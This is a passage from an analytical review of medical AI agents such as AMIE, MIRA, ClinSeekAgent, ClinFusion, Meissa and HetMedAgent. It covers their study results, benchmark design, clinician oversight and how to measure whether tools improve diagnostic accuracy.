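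The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage by requiring them to switch their cameras off, since AMIE has no face. The actors still tended to prefer the physicians for building rapport and partnership, though the difference was not significant. Actors and raters could often identify AMIE's consultations by its synthetic voice.

AMIE also made visible mistakes. In one consultation, it did not notice that the patient moved the left knee instead of the right. In separate automated tests, it scored 3% on nystagmus (involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremor and 29% on reading a patient's emotional state. Actors cannot fake a rash or many of these signs. The 100 scenarios left out conditions that involve them, so a neurologist could not rely on the 91% figure.

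### Real patients under a physician's watch

All of these patients were playing scripted roles. Catherine Pope, a sociologist at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that such studies are some distance from the "messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare." Google had by then begun to address this objection with a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) announced the study in March in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*.

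Patients chatted with AMIE by text before an appointment at a primary care clinic, while a physician followed each conversation live, ready to stop it. AMIE formed provisional diagnoses, then chose questions that would help distinguish between them. Google had adjusted the system for this study using feedback from clinicians and conversations with simulated patients. The results published in *The Lancet* in October 2026 cover 98 patients, while the preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), reports 100.

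The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation with any of the 98 patients. The true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as about 3%, because a problem that occurs in 3% of conversations has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 98 of them. At that rate, a clinic with 100 such conversations a day could see about three dangerous ones a day, so the result supports further supervised trials but not removing the supervisor.

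AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but neither the patient nor the clinic's staff received it. Evaluators rated the physicians' own plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Xing notes that this finding is missing from the June paper, which went back to using actors. The gap may be partly because the physicians met the patients, while AMIE had only the chat. Still, a plan that a patient can't afford or carry out is a poor one, and scores for agreement with guidelines would not reveal that problem.

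Every patient in the study used AMIE, and there was no control group. Patients' attitudes to AI became more positive after the chat, but the study can't show how they would have changed after a questionnaire or a call from a nurse, for example. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), names a possible benefit that only a comparison with ordinary visits could establish. Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care.

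### MIRA places orders in a record system

AMIE writes plans that someone else has to carry out. The agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) enters the orders itself.

MIRA works in a sandbox, a closed copy of a record system where its actions cannot affect patients. It communicates through FHIR, which commercial systems such as Epic and Oracle Health support. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs on the same kind of server, illustrates the two basic operations. A GET request reads data, such as a list of laboratory results, and a POST request creates a record, such as a drug order or a referral.

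MIRA has 11 tools, which offer more than 85,000 options:

| Purpose | Tools | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Earlier history (pancreatic cancer only), physical examination | – |
| Test | Laboratory, urine, microbiology, imaging | 246, 28 and 176 test codes; imaging by type and body region |
| Treat | Medication, procedure search, procedure order | Over 80,000 procedure codes |
| Organize | Plan, admission | – |

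MIRA orders a blood test, such as creatinine, by filling in its code. The server looks up the real patient's value in MIMIC-IV, the database of Boston hospital records, and returns it in FHIR format. For a procedure, MIRA first describes what it wants in plain words, and a search returns matching codes from the 80,000. The software blocks any output that is not a valid option, so MIRA can't order a test that doesn't exist, though it can still order the wrong one.

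The controller is GPT-4o, and the planning tool calls o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In a typical appendicitis case, the agent questions the patient, makes a plan, goes through a physical examination, blood tests and imaging, and then moves on to drugs, surgery and admission. Another language model plays the patient, using the history in the hospital's notes, and has the same limits as other simulated patients.

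### Thirty more correct diagnoses

MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of 574 emergency cases, which covered eight diseases. It found 146 of 148 cases of appendicitis but only 72.4% of pneumonias and 77.6% of urinary tract infections. Two groups of physicians in Germany worked on 311 of the cases with the same tools, through a screen that resembled a record system.

| Share of cases or items | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians | Six physicians of mixed experience |
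|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Physical examination requested | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Hospital's blood values also ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

MIRA correctly diagnosed about 30 more of the 311 patients than the board-certified group did. Its lead was largest for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%) and slight for blood clots in the lung and inflamed gallbladders.

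GPT-4o had done far worse as the doctor in AgentClinic. MIRA's planning tool may explain some of the difference, but the choice of cases also contributes. Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department agreed with the one at discharge, and reviewers removed 26 whose records lacked essential information. This kept the data clean but excluded patients whom the hospital's own doctors had first misdiagnosed. A real emergency department has to treat those patients too, and it sees far more than the eight diseases in the study.

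Xing also objects that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the physicians, and that the extra information could explain its accuracy. The physicians were free to order the same tests, so the comparison was fair in that sense. But the tools had no ready-made panels, such as a full blood count. A physician who would normally order a panel with one click had to tick each value separately, which takes a person time but takes MIRA almost none. Repeating the experiment with panels would show how much of the gap between MIRA and the physicians comes from the ordering screen.

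Ferber and colleagues reply that MIRA still ordered only half of what the hospital did, and that its choices were closer to the hospital's even on a measure that penalizes excess. The measure is the Tversky distance:

distance = 1 − c / (c + 2e + m)

Here c is the number of tests that both ordered, e the number of extra tests and m the number missed. Suppose the hospital measured 36 blood values. An agent that orders 20, of which 18 match, has a distance of 1 − 18/(18 + 4 + 18) = 0.55. A physician who orders 11, of which 10 match, has a distance of 1 − 10/(10 + 2 + 26) = 0.74, despite ordering fewer extra tests. These numbers are invented, but the published distances are similar, at 0.61 for MIRA and 0.78 for the board-certified physicians. The hospital's habits serve as the ideal, so a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis with ten values looks worse than one who needs twenty. Jacko makes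 the same point about the study's other measures of agreement with the record. The physicians ordered slightly more imaging than MIRA, and imaging costs more than blood tests and can expose patients to radiation.

### Prescriptions, admissions and errors

In the cases that MIRA and the board-certified physicians both diagnosed correctly, MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures in the hospital's records and the physicians requested 38.3%. MIRA's drug treatment also followed guidelines more often, by an average of 35 percentage points. For example, it was more likely to order intravenous fluids for pancreatitis. Some of that gap may again come from the setting, since a physician on a ward can rely on colleagues and standing orders for routine fluids. Neither MIRA nor the physicians always chose antibiotics that followed the guidelines.

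A physician who did not know the source of the orders checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidney function. With only 56 patients, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 5%. Of 468 individual prescriptions, 15 had the wrong route, such as tablet instead of injection, and 11 had the wrong dose. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse would catch many such errors, but the sandbox had neither. Every result in the sandbox came from an old record, so a wrong drug could not make a patient worse or change the next blood test.

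A modified version of MIRA decided whether 80 patients with pneumonia or a lung clot needed to be hospitalized. It admitted all 38 who did, along with 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 clot patients who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is better than sending home one who needs hospital care, but unnecessary admissions would fill beds that other patients need.

Ferber and colleagues report that MIRA's accuracy held up when they changed the patient's sex, language or beliefs about the illness, but the evidence is mixed. Changing the sex lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points over 80 cases (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). The drop was no longer significant after a correction for testing six changes at once, but that correction makes real effects harder to detect. A larger test of changing only the patient's sex would be easy to run because it doesn't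 need physicians.

MIRA's results are easier to check than AMIE's. MIRA's code is open, while outsiders cannot test AMIE, as Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre. GPT-4o may have seen some of the MIMIC-IV cases in training, and Ferber and colleagues suggest treating the accuracy they report as an upper bound. A hospital could test whether that accuracy holds on new cases by running the open code on its own recent records.

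### ClinSeekAgent searches the raw record

Each MIRA case contains one emergency visit. A patient with a long illness may have a record too large for a language model to read at once, so the main difficulty becomes finding the relevant entries. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), an agent trained to answer questions from such records answered 77% correctly, which its developers consider well below the accuracy needed for use without human checks.

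Most tests avoid the difficulty by selecting the evidence in advance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSeekAgent*, measured what happens when the model has to find it. They write each task as:

x = (p, t, q, M, Y)

Here p identifies the patient, t is the cutoff time, q is the question, M lists any linked images, and Y lists the permitted answers. The agent has 22 tools. Sixteen search the record by time, keyword, value or database query, and six process chest X-rays. The tools return only entries from before t. They also hide the diagnosis codes for the current stay, because hospitals assign these at the end of the stay and an agent that could read them would copy the answer.

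The test has 1,800 questions about text records and 989 that also involve chest X-rays. Many ask what happened next, such as which drugs the doctors ordered. If the true list has four items and the model lists five, three of them correct, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 67%. In the ready-made version of the text questions, the model receives up to 100 events from the previous 24 hours. Wu and colleagues also tried two intermediate versions, one with the whole record in the prompt and one that limited the agent to a single round of searches.

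| Average F1 (%) | Claude Opus 5, text | GPT-5.6 Sol, text | Claude Opus 5, with X-rays | GPT-5.6 Sol, with X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made evidence | 61.7 | 57.8 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Whole record in the prompt | 62.6 | 59.6 | 66.6 | 60.3 |
| One round of searches | 58.5 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| ClinSeekAgent, several rounds | 63.9 | 59.3 | 68.8 | 62.5 |

ClinSeekAgent outperformed the ready-made evidence in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. The gains are small, but when the GPT-5.6 Sol tests were run five times, the agent scored higher every time. The gains also varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5 gained 13.3 points on predicting orders and nothing on predicting risks such as death or readmission, where the ready-made evidence was already enough. Three other models improved less consistently, and of these, only Claude Opus 4.6 made a statistically significant gain.

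One case shows why several rounds of searching help. The first searches found that a patient had been taking a blood thinner and that a CT scan was pending. The agent then requested the CT report, which described a large bleed in the brain, and correctly predicted a drug that reverses the blood thinner. With only one round, the agent had no earlier results showing that the report mattered, and it predicted another dose of the blood thinner, which could have killed the patient.

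Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from searching in several rounds, not from access to more of the record. The table supports this for Claude Opus 5. For GPT-5.6 Sol on text questions, however, putting the whole record in the prompt did slightly better than the agent (59.6% against 59.3%), with one call to the model instead of five to ten. The better approach seems to depend on the length of the record. Below 30,000 tokens, the agent had no real advantage over a prompt containing either the ready-made evidence or the whole record. Above 250,000, it led the ready-made evidence by about 5 points and the whole-record prompt by 1 to 2. The prompt held at most 100,000 tokens, so the software had cut the oldest entries from these long records, and a model with room for all of them might narrow the gap. A developer could therefore start with the whole-record prompt and use the agent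 only for patients whose records don't fit.

Some of the agent's advantage on X-ray questions may come from reading radiologists' reports. In one example, the agent was asked to name the disease in the upper right lung. It found the radiologist's report on the same film, which mentioned an opacity there, and then used an imaging tool to diagnose pneumonia. Looking for an existing report is sensible in a hospital, but it would not help with a film that no radiologist has read.

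Fine-tuning can also teach a model to search records. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol work through 3,000 training questions from another benchmark, AgentEHR-Bench, and fine-tuned a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the trajectories. The smaller model's average F1 on new questions rose from 19.5% to 35.6%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.8% and above Claude Opus 5's 31.6%. After training, it consulted imaging reports or discharge notes in 74% of cases, up from 12%, and wrote complex database queries in 53%, up from under 1%. Claude Opus 5 had no such training on this benchmark, so the smaller model's lead over it may not carry over to a hospital that stores its records differently.

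## Combining trained-in skills with outside tools

When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on recorded searches, they moved part of ClinSeekAgent's skill into the model's weights. Developers can divide most clinical systems in this way. Perception, measurement, medical knowledge and control of the next step can each be inside the trained model or outside it, so a unified model and a tool-calling agent are two ends of a range. Five systems between those ends divide the work differently:

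| System | Perception | Measurement | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | Trained model and vision modules | Vision modules | Weights | Trained language model |
| ClinFusion | Trained model, with imaging tools as a second source | Imaging tools | Weights and searches | The model's own plan |
| CARE-X | Trained model with prediction layers | Outside software | Weights | A separate general model calls the software |
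| Meissa | Trained model, with imaging tools for harder cases | Imaging tools | Weights | Trained into the weights |
| HetMedAgent | Specialist models | Partly in the ultrasound report it receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, fixed rules and a clinician |

MedVersa is the hardest to classify because its language model delegates visual work as an agent would, but to modules within the same system. Ranjit and colleagues describe these as dedicated vision modules that were not trained jointly with the model's text generation. On CRIMSON, the clinical score for chest X-ray reports, MedVersa came second of four models on three datasets and last on the fourth. Report writing probably depends mostly on the language model, so these results are weak evidence of how well it delegates.

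### ClinFusion with and without tools

ClinFusion, a unified model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and its partners, handles 2D images, 3D scans and text. Its developers gave it a search tool that covers PubMed, textbooks, 18,000 clinical guidelines and 100,000 journal articles. They also added five imaging tools for CT scans and chest X-rays, one of which outlines 29 types of lesion in eight organs.

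The model first writes a plan that lists the tools in order. It then calls them and answers from the question, the image and the results. In one example, the lesion tool found four lung nodules, the largest 0.5 cm across, but the model wrote only "several millimeter-sized" nodules in its report. A template for measurements could preserve the exact count.

The table shows some of the 17 tests in *ClinFusion* that compare the model with and without tools. The report scores are F1 over abnormalities, and GPT-4.1 counted those that the model matched, missed or invented. The other scores are accuracy.

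| Test (scores in %) | 8B alone | 8B with tools | 32B alone | 32B with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports, CheXpert-Plus | 37.8 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 54.8 |
| Chest X-ray reports, IU-Xray | 57.3 | 59.9 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Chest CT, open questions (3D-RAD) | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.2 | 45.6 |
| Chest CT, multiple choice (3D-RAD) | 79.1 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Abdominal CT reports (AMOS) | 12.0 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 19.1 |
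| US medical exam (MedQA) | 72.6 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 32.6 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| Chinese medical exam (MedQA) | 89.1 | 84.3 | 93.8 | 94.5 |

Tools helped on every test at both model sizes, except for the Chinese exam at 8 billion weights. The developers blame the mostly English search library for that loss. On image tasks, the largest gains came on CheXpert-Plus reports and open questions about chest CT. Multiple-choice questions gained less, perhaps because the options already indicate what to look for. Other factors besides the type of task also matter, since the same X-ray tools added 12.4 points on CheXpert-Plus but only 2.6 on IU-Xray.

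The smaller model with tools beat the larger one without them on all nine image tests and on four of the eight text tests. A hospital with limited hardware may therefore gain more from adding tools than from quadrupling the model's size. Tools raised the average image score by 4.8 points for the smaller model and 4.1 for the larger one. On text, the gains were 5.7 and 3.5 points, which suggests that a larger model can replace some of the searching but less of the imaging software.

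The text averages include three doubtful scores. The small model's scores without tools on SuperGPQA and two other tests are identical to those of a competing model in the same table, Hulu-Med 7B, possibly because of a copying error. When these three tests are excluded, the average gain on text still falls, from 4.0 to 2.2 points.

Tools also more than made up for a drop in SuperGPQA score caused by medical training. Qwen3-VL 32B, the general-purpose model on which the larger ClinFusion is built, scored 47.4%. The score fell to 41.8% after medical training and rose to 50.9% with tools.

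Six radiologists also ranked anonymous reports on 300 cases and put ClinFusion with tools first. The paper reports a statistically significant lead over Gemini 3 Flash and Hulu-Med, but not over ClinFusion without tools. In the automatic tests, the models also received the reason for the scan and the areas to cover, which GPT-4.1 had extracted from the radiologist's own report, so they may have had more useful information than a real referral would provide.

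### Prediction layers and measuring tools in CARE-X

Ranjit and colleagues gave CARE-X, their chest X-ray model, three extra output layers. One estimates the probability of an abnormality, another estimates the probability that a tube or line is in the wrong place, and the third draws boxes around findings. Training these layers alongside text generation also improved the text. When CARE-X wrote the coordinates of findings as text, it did better on all eight measures of locating them than an otherwise identical model without the extra layers.

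On one set of films, a probability cut-off of 0.5 caught 94.3% of the abnormalities and wrongly flagged 34.4% of the normal cases. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 lowered these figures to 85.5% and 18.7%.

The team tested the layers on 1,047 films from a cardiac intensive care unit in India. CARE-X found about 24 of the 27 cases of free air in the abdomen, an emergency that MedGemma missed every time. At the reported specificity of 94%, it would also have flagged about 61 other films, so only roughly two in seven flagged films would have shown free air. CARE-X did much worse on fractures, finding 62% of them and wrongly flagging 36% of the films without one. The team chose the cut-offs on the same films used for testing, but cross-validation on four of the five conditions changed the results by less than four percentage points.

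CARE-X does not call measuring tools itself, so the team tested them with Qwen3-VL 4B. But CARE-X, working from the film alone, closed much of the gap between Qwen3-VL with and without them:

| Condition (F1 in %) | Qwen3-VL, film only | CARE-X, film only | Qwen3-VL with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70.5 | 86.9 | 96.0 |
| Widened mediastinum | 38.8 | 85.4 | 97.5 |
| Enlarged aortic knob | 26.0 | 81.0 | 99.8 |
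| Enlarged ascending aorta | 0.0 | 86.4 | 100.0 |

The tools scored an average of 13.4 points higher than CARE-X on these four conditions. As in the CXReasonAgent test, part of that gap is circular, because the correct answers came from the same kind of software measurement that the tools perform.

A smaller test avoids this problem by using 122 patients whose disease a CT scan had confirmed. Qwen3-VL identified 97 of them from the film alone and 115 with the tools. But the test included no healthy patients, so a program that always answered "enlarged" would have scored 100%.

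The measurements also depended on perception. For the results in the table, the team gave the model each film's view (PA or AP), which affects some cut-offs. When the model had to classify the view itself, it wrongly flagged about 25% of normal mediastinums instead of fewer than 1%. It also sometimes compared numbers wrongly, for example treating a ratio of 0.51 as above a cut-off of 0.55. A developer can prevent the second error by making the comparison in code, as CXReasonAgent does.

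### Meissa learns when to call

Meissa, from Chen and colleagues, trains control into the model's weights. The team wanted an agent that a hospital could run on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. They trained Qwen3-VL 4B on about 40,000 trajectories: 8,200 direct answers from Qwen itself, 9,800 direct answers from Gemini 3 Flash and 23,900 examples of Gemini working as an agent.

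The agent examples came in two versions. One kept Gemini's original reasoning, including reversals. The other kept the same actions but explained them in hindsight, with the answer known. Training on the hindsight version alone worked better on familiar benchmarks (66.1% against 57.6%), while training on the original reasoning alone worked better on new ones (49.7% against 47.2%). Training on both versions gave the best results on both kinds of benchmark (66.3% and 50.3%).

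The table compares the small model before and after this training with Gemini 3 Flash, all running as agents.

| Test (accuracy in %) | Qwen3-VL 4B | Meissa | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestAgentBench, chest X-rays | 46.6 | 62.8 | 72.7 |
| PathVQA, pathology images | 65.3 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| OmniMed, mixed images | 38.1 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| PubMedQA, questions with an abstract | 57.3 | 77.9 | 71.9 |
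| MedXpertQA, very hard questions | 23.9 | 36.0 | 69.2 |

Meissa kept much of the larger agent's skill on questions where the evidence is in an image or a supplied text, but it did not acquire Gemini's medical knowledge. It scored about half as high as Gemini on MedXpertQA, and on MedQA exam questions with debate it fell from 59.8% to 57.2%, against 88.7% for GPT-4V. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to act competes with remembering facts in a model this small.

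Some of the gains come from training on Gemini's answers rather than from learning to act as an agent. The team also trained the small model on the same questions with only Gemini's final answers. That version scored 76.8% on PubMedQA without acting as an agent, 1.1 points below Meissa. Across the tests, Meissa scored an average of 6.1 points higher than that version.

On ChestAgentBench, the team compared Meissa's own choices with two fixed strategies and a perfect chooser:

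| Strategy | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 54.2% | 1.2 s |
| Always use tools | 45.9% | 10.6 s |
| Meissa chooses | 62.8% | 4.1 s |
| Perfect choice for every question | 63.2% | 3.4 s |

Always using tools was worse than never using them, because long inputs and misleading results caused errors on some easy questions. Meissa answered 72% of questions directly. Its near-perfect record of choosing when to use tools is harder to believe. If the perfect score was calculated from the two fixed strategies, exactly one of them was right on 26.3% of the questions, and Meissa would have had to choose correctly on about 98% of those. The routers that Shihab and colleagues tested recovered only a small part of a comparable gap. Meissa's answers may have varied between runs, in which case it was not choosing between the same two answers used to calculate the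 perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also disrupted Meissa's tools on three sets of image questions, counting only questions where Meissa used them. Removing the tools lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, while replacing the images they returned with random ones lowered it by 13.9, so Meissa was clearly using those images. Meissa also has no reliable measure of its own uncertainty and no way to decline a question, so a hospital would need a separate rule for sending cases to a doctor.

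### The argument for specialist models

HetMedAgent has such a rule. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as a test of a broader argument:

1. Medical data are scarce, scattered across institutions and protected by privacy law, which makes a large medical foundation model hard to train.
2. General language models can reason about a whole case, but they are imprecise on signals such as heart tracings and sometimes invent facts.
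3. Specialist models are precise in one narrow field but cannot connect findings from several.
4. A wrong decision can kill, and somebody has to be accountable for it, so a clinician must have the final say.

They conclude that developers should combine general models, specialists and clinicians instead of building one medical model to do everything. The first premise has weakened, since ClinFusion's developers assembled 22.2 million training samples, but it still holds for unusual scans and rare diseases. The fourth premise applies equally to a unified model, so it is a reason to supervise models rather than to use specialists. The experiments mainly provide evidence about the second and third premises.

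HetMedAgent combines GPT-4o with two specialist models, one for electrocardiograms (heart tracings) and one for written reports of heart ultrasounds. The specialist models have only 46 million and 10 million weights. For 613 cases from 514 patients, the system predicted whether the patient would be hospitalized with heart disease within 180 days, why, and how severe the illness would be.

| System, average over three tasks | Area under the curve | F1 |
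|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o with the ECG specialist | 73.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o with the ultrasound specialist | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o with both | 79.8% | 77.3% |

The best competing multi-agent system averaged 75.5% and 71.7%. Adding either specialist improved the results, and adding both improved them more, which is good evidence for the second premise, at least for GPT-4o. The evidence for the third premise is weaker because the main results do not show how well the specialists make these predictions without GPT-4o. A simple statistical model that combines the two specialists' outputs would be a useful comparison.

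**Conflicting evidence.** Each specialist writes a finding, and the software calculates a confidence c from the probabilities of the words in it. The software then turns the findings into lists of numbers and compares their meanings. For specialist i, the conflict score δᵢ rises from 0 to 1 as its finding differs more from the others. The weight of its evidence is:

wᵢ = cᵢ(1 − δᵢ) / Σⱼ cⱼ(1 − δⱼ)

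GPT-4o receives each finding alongside its weight. With two specialists, however, the conflict score is the same for both and cancels out when the weights are calculated. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.6 and the conflict is 0.28, the weights are 0.648/1.08 = 0.6 and 0.432/1.08 = 0.4, the same as with no conflict. Weighting raised F1 by an average of 2.4 points over treating the specialists equally, but that gain must come from the confidences, not the conflict score.

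With three or more specialists, the formula would give less weight to one that disagrees with the others. That can be a mistake in medicine, because an ECG can reveal a rhythm disorder that no other test detects. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their confidence score measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the finding is right.

**Calling a clinician.** The system averages three kinds of uncertainty:

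U = (U_conf + U_conflict + U_coherence) / 3

U_conf is 1 minus the highest specialist confidence, U_conflict is the average conflict score, and U_coherence rises when successive steps of GPT-4o's reasoning have little in common. If U is above 0.5, a clinician reviews the case. With a highest confidence of 0.9, a conflict of 0.28 and an incoherence of 0.2, U is 0.19 and the recommendation goes out without review. Because U_conf uses only the highest confidence, it stays low when one specialist's confidence is high, even if another's is low.

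This rule sent 114 of the 613 cases (18.6%) to a clinician. F1 was about 1.5 times as high on the remaining cases, so the rule picked out difficult ones. In a second version, the threshold rises by 0.001 when the clinician accepts the recommendation and falls by 0.001 when the clinician changes it. Referrals dropped to 97, and the F1 ratio rose to about 1.7. The test used the correct answers from the records in place of a clinician's decisions, and real doctors would be less consistent.

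With equal steps, the threshold stops drifting only when clinicians change half of the cases they review, which a hospital may not want. If they change 30%, the threshold keeps rising and the system refers fewer patients, although nearly a third of the reviewed recommendations were wrong. To settle at a 10% change rate, the threshold would have to fall by 0.009 after each change and rise by 0.001 after each acceptance. Even then, mistakes in cases that no clinician reviewed would not affect it.

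### Can general models absorb the specialists?

One reply to Wang and colleagues is that general models keep learning what specialists do. For example, MedRAX's tools added far less to GPT-5.5 than to GPT-4o, and CARE-X learned to estimate from the film much of what Qwen3-VL needed software to measure. The six language models that Wang and colleagues tried in HetMedAgent are all about two years old.

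Specialist models can also produce training data. ClinFusion used them to outline lesions and organs in 1.1 million hospital CT scans that had no reports. Another model then described the marked slices, and the descriptions were assembled into reports for training. This gets around the shortage of labeled data, although a model trained on these reports may also learn the specialist models' mistakes.

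But ClinFusion also calls one of those specialists, the lesion model, as a tool. Even after training on reports built from the lesion model's output, ClinFusion did better on all seven CT tests when it had tools. This suggests that training on a specialist's output did not make the specialist redundant, though the other CT tools may account for some of the gain.

The reply is therefore strongest for recognizing common findings, where examples are plentiful and a category is a good enough answer. It is weaker for exact measurements and does not apply to facts that arose after training ended. It also holds only if someone keeps building specialist models for the general models to learn from.

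### What to train in and what to call

A developer can decide where each skill belongs by asking four questions:

| Question | Train it in if | Call a tool if |
|---|---|---|
| How precise must the output be? | A category or description is enough | A number must be exact or may fall near a cut-off |
| How fast does the knowledge change? | It is stable, like normal anatomy | It changes between training runs, like a guideline or a patient's potassium level |
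| How often is the skill needed? | In most cases | Rarely |
| How much data exists? | Enough to train and test on several hospitals' patients | Too little for the main model, but a good specialist exists |

The first two questions should take priority. A hospital may have millions of old potassium results to train a model on, but training cannot supply the level it needs for each patient this morning. Exact arithmetic also belongs in code, however often the model has practiced it.

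For everything else, the choice depends on how often the skill is used and what data is available. As a hypothetical example, suppose training and validating a skill costs $60,000 and each avoided tool call saves 3 cents. The skill would pay for itself after two million uses. If the developer replaces the model every year, breaking even takes almost 5,500 uses a day, which is plausible for describing chest X-rays across a large hospital network but not for grading a rare tumor.

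Many tasks need both trained-in skills and outside tools. To detect an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, a trained model can recognize the view and notice an obviously abnormal film, while software measures the cardiothoracic ratio and compares it with the cut-off. Every case requires deciding when to call a tool, so this skill is a good candidate for training if the hospital must run a small model, as Meissa illustrates. A strong general model may already decide well enough from written instructions. If a task needs precision but has neither a reliable tool nor enough data to build one, it should stay with a clinician.

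## Measuring whether tools improve the answer

Developers of medical agents usually report that their agent beats a language model working alone. The agent often also has a better prompt, more computation or extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed. *ReflecTool* (2025) describes a clinical agent that outscored language models working alone by more than 10 points but other kinds of agent by only 3. Most of its lead over the language models probably came from features that the other agents share.

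### A fair comparison

A fair test gives every system the same cases and uses the same controller wherever there is one. It measures five scores:

| Score | What the system works with |
|---|---|
| Alone | The controller gets the whole case, including the images, and no tools |
| Own choice | The controller gets the same case and decides which tools to call |
| Correct routing | The controller gets the same case and the results of the calls an expert would make |
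| Best single tool | One tool answers without a controller |
| Unified model | A unified medical model answers from the same case |

The differences between the scores isolate different effects:

- **Own choice minus alone** is the net effect of giving this controller these tools, including the harm from bad calls.
- **Correct routing minus own choice** is what the controller loses by calling the wrong tools, calling them incorrectly or stopping too early.
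- **Correct routing minus alone** is what the tools' results are worth to a controller that always gets the right ones.
- **Own choice minus best single tool** shows whether the controller adds anything. On one CheXbench task, MedRAX scored lower than CheXagent, one of its own tools.
- **Own choice minus unified model** tells a buyer which system is more accurate but not why, because the two also differ in size and training.

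The first three differences are linked:

own choice − alone = (correct routing − alone) − (correct routing − own choice)

If a controller scores 70% without tools, 82% with correct routing and 76% when it chooses the tools itself, the tools could add 12 points, but its routing errors lose 6 of them. If it scores only 66% when it chooses the tools itself, the agent is worse than the controller alone even though the tools are good, and the developer should improve the controller. If it scores 70% even with correct routing, better routing won't help, and the developer needs better tools or a controller that makes better use of their results.

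Tools can raise overall accuracy while also making many right answers wrong. If they correct 15 wrong answers in 100 cases and spoil 9 right ones, accuracy rises by 6 points, but a hospital would want to know whether the 9 spoiled answers include missed emergencies. The two counts also help readers judge whether the gain could be due to chance. If the tools had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the 24 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would occur about 31% of the time. With 150 corrected and 90 spoiled answers in 1,000 cases, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

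The test also has to record costs, because the computation used for tools could have been used in other ways. If a case costs 5 cents with tools and 1 cent without, and accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, each additional correct answer costs 4/0.06 ≈ 67 cents. The cost per additional correct answer was very high when Liu and colleagues tested OpenManus. A stricter comparison would give the controller the same budget without tools, for example by having it answer several times and taking a vote.

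Few published experiments include all the comparisons needed to measure whether tools improve the answer. ClinFusion compares the same model with and without tools, and MedAgent-Pro also separates the effect of the plan from that of the tools. CSRL does not report results for an untrained controller with the same tools.

### MedCTA's three settings

*MedCTA* comes closer to the full design. Each of its 107 tasks has an image and a question that does not reveal which tools to use. Clinicians checked the questions, the answers and a reference sequence of two to four tool calls for each task. The developers ran 18 models as agents on every task. They also gave three of these models the reference sequence and tested ten models without tools. Only GPT-5.4 has a score in all three settings.

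| Score out of 100 | Own choice | Correct routing | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5 | 49.5 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 66.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 49.5 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.1 | – | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9 | – | 30.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | – | – | 45.8 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | – | – | 39.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored 29.2 points lower as an agent than it did alone. Its own use of the tools accounts for 18.0 of those points, but even with correct routing it scored 11.2 points lower than it did alone. Correct routing raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 35.1 points, but that gain measures how much its own choices had lowered its score. Without a score for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, it is unclear whether the tools helped it at all. MedGemma 4B, a small unified model, beat all 18 agents.

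The developers blame the controllers. In 64.2% of runs, the agent made a protocol error, such as a request that the software could not read. In 99.2%, it made fewer tool calls than the reference sequence contains. The first failure in a run was a protocol error in 58.3% of cases and a wrong choice of tool in 41.6%, so it was almost never an error in medical reasoning.

### Other explanations for the gap

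MedCTA's general-purpose tools read text in images, describe a whole image or one region, search the web and calculate. A written description adds little for a controller that can see the scan, and it may omit the finding that matters. In one case, an agent using Qwen3.5-9B had to identify the type of clot on an abdominal CT scan. The description tool returned only a general account of the liver and its vessels, and the agent answered deep vein thrombosis, which usually affects the leg. The clot was in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver. A specialist model for outlining vessels might have found it, but MedCTA has no such tool, so its results can't show whether specialist tools help.

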